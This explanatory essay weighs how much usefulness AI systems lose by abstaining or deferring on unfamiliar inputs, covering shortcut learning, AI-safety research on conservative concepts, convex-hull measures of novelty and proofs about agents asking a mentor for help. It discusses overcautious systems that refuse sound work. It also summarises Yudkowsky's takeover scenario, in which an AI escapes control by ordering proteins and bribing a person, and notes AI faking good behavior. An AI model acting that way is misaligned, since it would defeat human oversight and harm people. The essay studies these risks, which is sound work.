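# What AI systems lose in usefulness when they decline every unfamiliar situation

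## Three ways to handle an unfamiliar situation

An AI system learns from a finite set of examples, and in use it meets situations unlike any of them. One proposed safeguard is for the system to stop when this happens, either by giving no answer and taking no action (abstention) or by handing the decision to a person or another trusted decider (deferral). The main objection is that this makes the system less useful. Science, engineering and long-range planning consist largely of situations that nobody has met before, so a system that declines them all can't do the work for which people most want capable systems, and a developer who keeps the safeguard may lose out to one who drops it. The strength of this objection depends on whether the system stops whenever an input is new or only when its training data don't determine the right answer. These two triggers often give different results.

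Declining an unfamiliar situation is different from refusing a harmful request. A chatbot that will not explain how to make a nerve agent applies a rule about content, and its developers may have seen that request thousands of times. A recipe for a new ceramic, by contrast, may be harmless but resemble nothing in the training data.

### Why a learned rule can fail away from its examples

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), retells a well-known story about a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. In the story, the US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American tanks. It did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that the pictures of Soviet tanks all came from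 a sunny day and those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The story is a parable. *Detecting Tanks* quotes the 1992 text behind it, which already uses the word "legend" and describes a network that sorts photographs of woods with tanks from photographs of woods without them. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects a few decades of retellings, which disagree about the tanks and the weather, and concludes that the events probably never happened. The logic still holds, because a rule about tanks and a rule about brightness fit every photograph equally well, and more photographs from the same two days would not distinguish them. Testing on held-back photographs would not help either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test sets often contain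 the same accidental pattern as the training data, so the failure appears only when the system is used somewhere else.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documents a counterpart in medicine. The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking images by hospital, without looking at the lungs, scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images. The pneumonia network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. That drop could have many causes, so the researchers also built training sets that differed only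 in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on those from the original systems. When the rates differed tenfold, its performance improved on images from the original systems but not on those from Indiana.

Two years later, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same kind of failure in COVID-19 detection systems. Among the partial remedies tested in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026), the best results came from rebalancing the training data and also training the network to keep the misleading feature separate from the medical one. But somebody had to identify and label the misleading feature beforehand, such as the patient's sex in one test. Rules for stopping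 and asking are meant for cases where nobody has identified the misleading feature.

### The three rules, applied to a furnace

In a hypothetical ceramics plant, a learned system decides which proposed recipes may go into the furnace. It was trained on the engineers' past decisions, but nobody recorded the reasons for them. Every recipe the engineers accepted ran below 900 °C and contained no lead, and every recipe they rejected ran above 900 °C and contained lead. The system receives two new recipes. Recipe A runs below 900 °C and contains no lead, but it uses an element that appears in no earlier recipe. Recipe B also runs below 900 °C, but it contains lead.

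A system that uses **novelty-based abstention** declines every unfamiliar input or refers it to a person. An input is unfamiliar if it is unlike the training examples by some stated measure. Researchers also call such inputs atypical or out-of-distribution. Suppose the plant counts a recipe as familiar if some earlier recipe used the same elements at a temperature on the same side of 900 °C. Neither A nor B is familiar by this measure, so the system declines both.

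**Ambiguity-based deferral** uses the consistent hypotheses, which are the candidate rules that fit all the training data seen so far. Suppose there are three: accept whatever is cool, accept whatever is lead-free, and accept only what is both. All three accept A, so the system accepts it. They disagree about B, so the system asks an engineer.

**Unchecked extrapolation** means applying one of the three rules, say the temperature rule, to every input. The system then accepts both A and B. If training had settled on the lead rule instead, the system would have rejected B just as firmly, and the engineers could not have told from the records which verdict was wrong.

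Let *d*(*x*) be the distance from an input *x* to the nearest training example, *t* a threshold, and *V* the set of hypotheses consistent with the training data. Under novelty-based abstention, a system answers only if *d*(*x*) ≤ *t*. Under ambiguity-based deferral, it answers only if *h*(*x*) is the same for every *h* in *V*. Under unchecked extrapolation, it picks a single *h* from *V* and always answers *h*(*x*).

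Accepting recipe A is only as safe as the list of hypotheses. None of the three mentions the new element. A fourth rule, "accept what is cool, lead-free and made only of elements already on file", also fits the records, and adding it to the list makes A ambiguous, so the system defers. If the designers keep adding such rules, the rules will disagree about every new recipe, and ambiguity-based deferral will become novelty-based abstention. If they leave out the correct rule, the system accepts a bad recipe without deferring. The assumption that the correct rule is on the list is called realizability. Taylor and colleagues single it out as a strong requirement of "knows what it knows" learning, a formal framework for ambiguity-based deferral.

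The system also has to ask about the right thing. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI safety, describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has learned to sort images by brightness. It shows its user patches of random pixels at intermediate light levels. The baffled user labels them all "not tanks", and the classifier learns a more precise brightness rule that is still wrong. In the furnace example, a system that assumes the rule is about temperature and asks only where the limit lies will never find out about lead.

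Novelty-based abstention depends on a measure of how far an input is from familiar ones, and that measure can be unreliable. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual measures, which rely on what a classifier has learned, cannot be trusted to detect new kinds of input. A network that has learned only what separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other. In one demonstration, they trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A system can therefore follow the abstention rule exactly and still act on inputs that any person would call new.

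### Coverage and error rate

Coverage and error rate describe the trade-off in a stopping rule. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts or answers by itself, and the error rate is the share of those decisions that it gets wrong. The table applies the three rules to ten recipes. The assumptions are that the engineers object only to lead, that heat makes no difference, and that one of the three recipes with a new element gives off harmful fumes, which nobody knew in advance. Unchecked extrapolation uses the temperature rule, and the system learns nothing between recipes.

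| Recipes | Correct verdict | Novelty-based abstention | Ambiguity-based deferral | Unchecked extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: cool, lead-free, known elements | accept | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 3–4: hot, leaded, known elements | reject | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 5–6: like A, harmless new element | accept | declines | accepts | accepts |
| 7: like A, harmful new element | reject | declines | accepts (wrong) | accepts (wrong) |
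| 8–9: like B | reject | asks | asks | accepts (wrong) |
| 10: hot, lead-free, known elements | accept | asks | asks | rejects (wrong) |
| **Coverage** | | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Error rate** | | 0 of 4 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 10 |

Ambiguity-based deferral gives up three decisions and avoids three of the four errors that unchecked extrapolation makes. Novelty-based abstention gives up three more decisions to avoid the remaining error, and two of those three would have been right. If an engineer is available, the referred cases take up the engineer's time. Otherwise, the plant loses the recipes. The error rate of unchecked extrapolation is partly luck, because the system would have made one mistake in ten instead of four if it had used the lead rule in place of the temperature rule.

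The trade-off is general. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that may decline to answer, notes that a system can raise its accuracy by deciding only the cases it is surest of, and that neither extreme of the trade-off is useful in practice. Many such systems can be adjusted to decline more or less often. The classic rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970, is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely label falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate if the probability estimates are good, and it always lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged.

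Coverage can mislead, though, because it counts every input alike. If the plant's next hundred recipes were ninety-four routine ones and the six unfamiliar ones from the table, novelty-based abstention would reach 94% coverage and still decline every unfamiliar recipe. In a laboratory that tries only new recipes, the same rule would have zero coverage. Of the five good recipes in the table, novelty-based abstention accepts only the two that are of a kind the plant already makes.

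Assuming that the system learns nothing along the way also makes novelty-based abstention look better than it is. Suppose an engineer rejects recipe 8 and the system learns from the answer. That eliminates the temperature rule. The two remaining hypotheses both reject recipe 9, so the system can reject it without asking. They disagree about recipe 10, so the system still has to ask, and the answer rules out one of them. The system asks two questions instead of three, and it can apply what it learned to every later recipe with a familiar mix of elements. Under novelty-based abstention, the answer about recipe 8 helps only with recipes that closely resemble it.

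### Where the rules come from

The distinction between novelty and ambiguity is older than its use in AI safety. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish "novelty rejection", for inputs too unlike the training examples, from "ambiguity rejection", for regions where the classifier cannot recover the right answer. Their definition of ambiguity is broader than disagreement among consistent hypotheses because it also includes cases where the outcome is partly random. If the same recipe sometimes cracks and sometimes does not, no amount of asking will produce a rule that is always right.

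In AI safety, the idea took shape around 2016 in response to a different worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI was concerned with how little a highly capable system that makes things for its user can learn from a handful of examples. His Arbital page *Conservative concept boundary* describes what he called the burrito problem. A designer shows the system five burritos and five other objects, then asks it to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the examples may well permit a poisonous burrito, since none of the negative examples was poisonous. Adding one poisoned example still leaves out all the other poisons. Yudkowsky proposed that the system learn a simple rule that admits as few things as possible, without being so narrow that it admits only the five original burritos.

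He extended the idea from objects to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, because people usually make burritos that way, and would not build molecular machinery to do it even if it could. He anticipated the objection that this would make the system less useful, and wrote that the point "isn't to cripple the AI's abilities". He wanted a backstop in case some other safeguard has a loophole and the system arrives at a wildly destructive plan. Such a plan probably contains a very unusual step, which the system would not carry out automatically. Where an unusual step is the better choice, for instance because every ordinary plan has worse side effects, the system would flag it for the user to check.

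That is a reply in principle, since Yudkowsky did not estimate how many steps of a useful plan would need a flag. He also granted that the proposal has the usual problems of relying on a user's check. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* lists detecting and flagging such steps as an unsolved problem. Still, flagging a step takes up someone's attention, where forbidding it would rule out the plan.

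Taylor and colleagues, Yudkowsky among them, list the two ideas as separate research problems in their agenda. "Inductive ambiguity identification" is the problem of getting a system to notice when its data do not settle a case, and to query the user only when necessary. "Conservative concepts" is the problem of getting a system to avoid odd cases that satisfy a goal only literally. Their example is a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and is told to make more. If its concept of a screwdriver is too loose, it can make tiny, useless ones because they are cheap. A concept that covers only the 10,000 it has seen is too tight, and the system reports that it cannot make any new screwdrivers, which is a clear case of the usefulness objection. Jessica Taylor accepted some loss of this kind in a talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She said a conservative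 system might reject perfectly good sandwiches, but she thought that mistake less risky than letting a toxic one through.

The agenda also suggests that the two problems could be connected by defining the conservative concept as the set of things that are unambiguously positive. In the furnace example, these are the recipes that every consistent hypothesis accepts. Recipe A would then count as conservative despite its new element, which would restore much of the lost usefulness.

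Researchers already disagreed about whether that is safe enough. In a March 2016 comment on the burrito problem, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wrote that the natural approach was to spread probability over many ideas of what a burrito is and make the thing most likely to be one. Yudkowsky doubted that this was equivalent to using a narrow concept. He replied that if the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the system might push freshness to some bizarre extreme, or make a strange object whose appearance tricks people into being certain it is a burrito. He acknowledged that a rich enough set of hypotheses might prevent this, but did not think it was obvious that it would.

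The disagreement matters most when the system generates its own candidates. An engineer who brings ten recipes to the furnace is not looking for gaps in the system's list of hypotheses. But a system that searches millions of recipes for the cheapest one that is acceptable under all its hypotheses may well find such a gap, because a recipe whose low cost comes from a flaw that no hypothesis covers will rank first.

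## The argument that new science and engineering require unfamiliar situations

The usefulness objection rests on two premises:

1. The research, design and planning that people most want from capable AI systems produce things that are absent from the training data.
2. A system under novelty-based abstention declines such things or passes them to a person.

If new science and engineering require unfamiliar situations, a system that declines all of them fails at the work its developers built it to do. Deferring to a person reduces this problem only when the person can answer. An engineer can often say whether a recipe containing lead may go into a furnace, but nobody can tell a system whether an unproved theorem is true, so in research, deferring may amount to abstaining.

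*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives a strong form of the premise that research requires unfamiliar situations. It describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, although evolution never selected them for either. On this view, a system is generally intelligent because it can handle unfamiliar situations, so one that declined all of them would never use the ability that made it worth building.

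### Yudkowsky on weak and safe acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2016 wanted systems to flag the unusual steps in their plans, gave the most extreme version of the objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that computing power and knowledge of algorithms keep spreading, so within a few years of the first group being able to build an AI that could kill everyone, several others will be able to as well. A group that builds only a weak system, which he compares to a sponge because both are very safe, does nothing to stop the others.

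Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", one large enough to prevent anyone else from building the deadly system. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, which he offers as a rough measure of the power required and says he doesn't advocate. A "pivotal weak act" would achieve the same result with a system too weak to be dangerous, but he writes that there are none. He also argues that an AI that can't generalize far beyond its training can't build nanotechnology, because it would need to learn from a million failed attempts, which isn't feasible.

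This is an argument against weak systems, and a stopping rule need not make a system weak. Yudkowsky himself writes that the builders of a safe system would have to run it at a level where it could kill everybody, with a design that keeps it from doing so. A system that can design nanotechnology but asks before building any would fit that description. His argument is a stronger objection to relying on the system to ask, because people would use such a system for things they could not work out themselves, and the person it asks may not know enough to answer well.

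His support for the claim about weak acts is also thin. He argues that nobody has named one and that there is no reason to expect one to exist, which is far from a proof. The claim also matters only to someone who accepts that a pivotal act is necessary. If it isn't, a system that only speeds up ordinary research would be worth having, and its usefulness would depend on how much of that research a stopping rule prevented.

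### Armstrong on extending concepts

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, reaches a similar conclusion from his work on AI safety. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he describes what he calls model splintering, which happens when the concepts designers used to define a system's goals stop fitting the world. Concept extrapolation means extending those concepts to the new situation. For example, physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the new concept clearly developed from the old one. Sometimes an old concept develops into more than one new concept. The old notion of temperature led to one concept in physics and another in the study of how hot a day feels.

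Armstrong thinks this is unavoidable because training data is always insufficient, a premise of *Concept Extrapolation*, his collection of posts on the subject. A 2023 primer of the same name, which he co-wrote with Franklin, Gorman and others, likewise argues that AI alignment needs the skill. If people want an AI to help bring about a flourishing world, somebody has to extend the concept of flourishing to futures that no example covers. A system that always stopped in unfamiliar situations would avoid this problem only by not helping to bring about those futures.

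Armstrong also treats novelty as a continuum, from a car in a new color, which is obviously still a car, to a change in the basic description of reality. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows longer almost every day, so almost every day differs from all earlier ones in that respect. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly. A system that stopped at every novelty would therefore never act, so any workable rule has to specify which novelties should make it stop.

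Armstrong calls asking a person "more of a practical stopgap for current systems". In *Reward splintering for AI design* he wants an AI that checks in with people at first and carries on by itself once they can no longer guide it. This is nearly the opposite of the safeguard, and his evidence for it is modest. He told AXRP that no theory shows either that such extrapolation can succeed or that it must fail, and his experiments so far used simple image classifiers. He also thinks choosing between candidate extrapolations is easier than getting the right one onto the list, which is the problem of realizability again. His argument makes a good case that someone must extend concepts to new situations, but it gives much less reason to think a system could safely do so alone.

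### How the description decides what is unfamiliar

The argument that declining unfamiliar situations blocks research assumes there is a way to tell unfamiliar situations from familiar ones. Any such method works from a description of the input, and the same input can count as familiar under one description and unfamiliar under another.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a common geometric measure, the convex hull of the training examples. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside counts as extrapolation. If each example has two measurements, one can draw the examples as dots on paper and stretch a rubber band around them, and the hull is everything inside the band. For any number of measurements, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the examples, with weights that are never negative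 and add up to 1.

Suppose the training examples are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both measurements range from 0 to 1, so the new point (0.9, 0.9) is within the known range on each. But the hull is a triangle in which the two coordinates add up to at most 1, and the new point's coordinates add up to 1.8, so it is outside the hull. Being within the known range on every measurement is therefore necessary for a point to be inside the hull, but not sufficient.

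The more measurements each example has, the more likely a new example is to fall outside the range of the training examples on at least one of them. If there are *N* training examples and the measurements are independent, the chance that a new example falls within the range on one measurement is (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1), and the chance that it does so on all *d* measurements is that fraction raised to the power *d*. With 1,000 training examples, the chance is 99.8% for one measurement, 82% for 100 and 13.5% for 1,000. A gray image 32 pixels square has 1,024 measurements, although neighboring pixels are far from independent.

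The hull is a much stricter test than the range. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if the number of examples, *N*, is greater than 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and to 0 if *N* is smaller. For *d* = 100, the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion examples, and it nearly doubles with every two further dimensions. The theorem concerns a limit, so the figure for 100 dimensions is only a guide to the scale.

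Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a trained network that summarizes each image in 512 numbers, picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
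| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A system that acted only inside the convex hull of its training data would handle 90% of the ImageNet test images under the shortest description and 1% of the same images under the longest, although all of them were ordinary. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* also reports that most test images in standard collections lie considerably outside the hull. By this measure, a system that declined every unfamiliar case would refuse nearly all routine work along with new science, which is a greater loss than the objection claims. Balestriero and colleagues argue instead that lying outside the hull is a poor sign that a network will fail, since networks perform well on such images.

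Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) offers the opposite reading in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepting the geometry but arguing that the description has too many dimensions. In a simple example, a single quantity varies along a line, and two artificial neurons each respond most strongly to a different value of it. Any value between two training values lies inside their hull on the line. But plotting the two neurons' responses against each other turns the line into a curve, and the same in-between values now fall outside the hull because they are no longer on the straight segment that joins the curve's ends.

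To undo this effect, Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in the last internal layer of several image classifiers. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifiers' accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer. Most test images lay inside the hull in this compressed space. Distance from the nearest training examples tracked accuracy better than whether an image lay inside the hull.

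For a stopping rule, closeness in a compressed space looks more useful than the hull because it is somewhat related to whether the system will be right. But the experiments used small networks and two standard image collections, and the test images came from the same collections as the training images. The results therefore do not show how the measure would work on a new kind of material or a new theorem. Compression can also discard differences that matter. For example, the network that had learned only to tell cats from dogs might classify an airplane as either.

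The premise therefore holds only for a given measure of unfamiliarity. A system that describes situations in fine detail declines almost everything, while a coarse description leads it to accept many new things, perhaps without noticing that they are new. In the formal guarantees for systems that ask for help, the number of questions can also grow with the dimension.

### New results from familiar steps

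Research often produces new things by familiar steps. A long multiplication may give a number that nobody has written down before, even though every step follows a rule that children learn. Much of mathematics works this way at a larger scale. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof of a new theorem would therefore count as unfamiliar if novelty were measured by the theorem, even if every inference in it were routine.

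In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten AI results that each settled, or made substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. Scientific American reported that experts who read the proofs said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The complaint was about credit, but it also suggests that a new result can draw heavily on known ideas, though it doesn't show that every step was routine.

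A system that stopped only at unfamiliar steps could therefore do much research that a system declining every unfamiliar situation could not. But checking each step separately would miss dangers that come from combining familiar steps. Buying bleach, buying ammonia and pouring a liquid into a bucket are all ordinary, but together they can produce a toxic gas. The system would also stop at research that requires a new kind of step. Physicists could not have reached relativity through Newtonian calculations without changing what they meant by mass and time. The objection still applies fully to research of that kind, and partly wherever the danger lies in the combination of steps.

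### Advice and action

A system can also describe a new thing without making it. If the rule restricts only what the system does, it can propose any recipe, and a person decides what goes into the furnace. Someone then has to spend time reading the proposals, but the system can still contribute ideas that appear nowhere in its training data.

Joe Carlsmith's standard in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* supports a narrower rule of this kind. He argues that an AI need only behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, meaning those that give it a chance to go rogue. An odd question in number theory is unfamiliar, but it usually offers no such chance. Carlsmith acknowledges that his argument doesn't resolve some worries, including that an AI might fake good behavior.

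Yudkowsky would not accept the distinction between advice and action for a system much smarter than people. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that producing outputs for humans to look at is probably enough for such a system to escape control. In his illustration, an AI acts only by sending messages. It emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know what the proteins are for to mix them.

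The protection therefore depends on whether people can evaluate a proposal before they act on it. If they can, the usefulness objection is weak, apart from the delay. If they can't, they will either follow the proposal blindly and lose the protection, or ignore it and get no use from it.

### Uncertainty about facts and about what people want

Some unfamiliar situations raise questions that an experiment can answer, and others raise questions about what people want. Armstrong's example of the second kind is an AI that learns from videos of happy people. It might conclude that its task is to produce more such videos or to make more people happy. Both goals fit all the training data, and more research in physics or chemistry would not reveal which one its designers meant.

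Armstrong and Filan tried to separate the two sorts of question in their AXRP interview. Filan pointed out that some new features of the world, such as a longer blockchain, make no important difference, while others, such as everyone losing consciousness, would matter enormously. Armstrong replied that people use their own judgment to tell the two apart. Filan later asked how an AI should treat his bank balance once the blockchain had grown longer. Armstrong said the AI needs information about what Filan wants the money for, and that the rest is mostly empirical. When Filan pressed him on how a program would determine that it should ignore the blockchain, Armstrong suggested criteria such as simplicity and people's preferences about their own preferences, but he had no finished method.

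If a system could reliably separate factual questions from questions about people's aims, it could investigate unfamiliar facts by itself and ask people only about their aims. This would help more with research than with long-range planning. A team that wants a stronger alloy can usually say what it wants in advance, so most of the remaining questions are factual. A fifty-year plan for a city will raise choices that its residents have never considered, so the system would have to keep asking them what they want. Investigating unfamiliar facts can also be dangerous, even when an experiment could settle them. For example, someone could test whether a new vapor is poisonous by exposing people to it.

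### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a favorable field for testing unfamiliar output. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. The average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

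If the model had declined every question whose answer was missing from its training data, it would presumably have written almost none of this. Its errors did little damage, because OpenAI could fix them by taking down or correcting files. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one affected all three, and revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who noticed. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

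Even a large result can be quick to check. For an earlier claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, Mint reports OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 hours to formalize and verify it. Once a proof is written in Lean, a computer can check its logic without relying on the system that wrote it.

Much of the October release lacks that protection. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack a formal check. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, and International Business Times describes the results on famous problems as unconfirmed.

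Checking the results outside Lean takes scarce human labor, and the model can produce manuscripts faster than experts can read them. In February, when OpenAI tried its model on ten research problems, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is "hard to establish without expert review". Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that, after the October release, a senior mathematician found a paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

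Lean can verify a system's proof of the wrong theorem, because it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to judge whether that statement expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind.

Even whether a result is new can be hard to establish. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there means only that he does not know of a solution. If an AI system had used such a list to decide which problems to decline, it would have treated published mathematics as unfamiliar.

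OpenAI could instead have withheld every result that Lean had not verified. That rule would have held back more than half of the main results, at least for a time, and kept the rest however unfamiliar they were. In mathematics, then, a stopping rule can depend on whether a check has succeeded, regardless of how novel the answer is.

### When the check is a physical trial

A chemist has no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a new drug harms the liver. Computer models and tests on cells can rule out some candidates, but eventually somebody has to give the drug to animals and then to people, and a bad candidate may injure them during the test.

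On average, trying a new candidate is worth *pV* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*L*, where *p* is the chance that the candidate is good, *V* is its value if it is, *c* is the cost of a test, and *L* is the damage a bad candidate does during the test. Suppose that one candidate in ten is good, a good one is worth 100, and a test costs 1. One in ten is close to the ratio of OpenAI's 372 groups of results to its 4,000 problems, although that ratio also depends on which results the company chose to publish.

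In mathematics, a failed attempt does almost no damage, so *L* is close to 0 and each attempt is worth about 9 on average. A rule that declines all new candidates gives up that value each time. If a bad candidate does 10 units of damage, the gains and losses cancel out on average. If it does 50, each attempt loses 36 on average, and declining every candidate is better than trying every one.

People in such fields rarely have to choose between those extremes. They can test on cells before animals, build a small model before a bridge, or use a chemistry model only on compounds for which its makers say it is reliable. Each measure reduces *L* or raises *p*, but takes time and money that a mathematician with a proof checker doesn't need to spend. Yudkowsky's point about nanotechnology concerns the extreme case, where failed attempts are so damaging that nobody can learn from many of them. He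 infers that a useful system must generalize correctly far beyond its training. But the damage a failure could do is also the best reason to have someone review the plan before the first trial, provided that person can understand it.

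## Proofs about asking for help in unfamiliar states

Asking before acting matters most when nobody can undo a mistake. Several researchers have proved how well an agent can do in this case while asking for help less and less often. The agents they study repeatedly observe the state of their surroundings and choose an action.

### Why trial and error fails

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell which is which. Trying an unknown action may lead to Hell, but avoiding unknown actions could mean missing Heaven.

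*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version with exact rewards. In one world, action *a* earns 1 point per round, while action *b* drops the agent into a trap where it earns 0 forever. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that starts with *a* with probability *p* falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second, so in at least one of them the risk is 50% or more. Over *T* rounds in that world, it loses at least about *T*/2 points on average. Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than a benchmark, here the best possible behavior. An agent learns successfully if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero, and no agent can achieve that in both worlds.

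Most of learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some proofs assume there are no traps, and others assume the agent is reset to its starting point from time to time. A third kind judges the agent only against what is still possible from its current position, so an agent stuck where every action is equally bad counts as successful.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that the third kind of guarantee can be dangerous. It covers agents that are certain to eventually act optimally, from wherever they are, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never stop trying things, because one more attempt might lead to maximal reward forever. If the real environment offers no such reward, every event that stays within the agent's reach eventually happens. That includes its own destruction,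 so the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

An agent that starts without knowledge of its environment therefore needs a person or trusted program it can ask for help. These papers call this helper a mentor (Kosoy says "advisor"). When the agent asks, the mentor chooses the action.

### Asking when no similar case is on record

In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, a state is a list of *n* numbers, and the agent can measure the distance between any two states. A separate default algorithm learns to predict what the mentor would do. At each step the agent does the following:

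1. It observes the state and computes the default action.
2. It looks through a record of earlier states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar. Among those where the mentor chose this same action, it finds the nearest.
3. If the nearest one is farther away than a threshold *ε*, or if there is none, the agent asks. It takes the mentor's action and adds the case to the record.
4. Otherwise it takes the default action.

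On a fixed share of the familiar steps, chosen at random, the agent also asks what the mentor would have done. It still takes the default action on those steps and uses the answers only to improve later predictions.

Suppose the state is just the temperature of a furnace, and the threshold is 10 degrees. The record has two cases, one at 700 °C where the mentor kept heating and one at 900 °C where the mentor shut the furnace down. At 705 °C the default action is to keep heating, and the agent does so because the mentor did the same only 5 degrees away. At 800 °C it asks for help because neither case is within 10 degrees. At 895 °C, if the default action is still to heat, it also asks, because the mentor acted differently in the nearby case at 900 °C. The rule is therefore a little more discerning than abstaining in every unfamiliar state, because it depends on whether the action is new in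 similar states.

The safety proof depends on an assumption called local generalization: an action that the mentor takes in one state is almost as good as the mentor's own choice in a similar state. Let *μ*(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the mentor's action in *s*. For some constant *L* and any two states *s* and *s′*,

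|*μ*(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − *μ*(*s*, *m*(*s′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance from *s* to *s′*).

If the default action matches what the mentor would do, nothing is lost. If it doesn't, the record contains a state within *ε* of the current one where the mentor took that action, so the mistake lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* × *ε*. With *L* = 2 and *ε* = 0.01, that is 2 percentage points. The total reduction is at most *L* × *ε* times the number of wrong default actions, and standard results in learning theory show that this number is small.

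The total matters because small risks accumulate. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% on each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose a smaller threshold for a longer run, so that the total expected damage shrinks toward zero as the planned number of steps grows. They prove that any algorithm with this property also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. In that comparison, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately, so an agent that ends up in Hell while its mentor reaches Heaven scores very badly.

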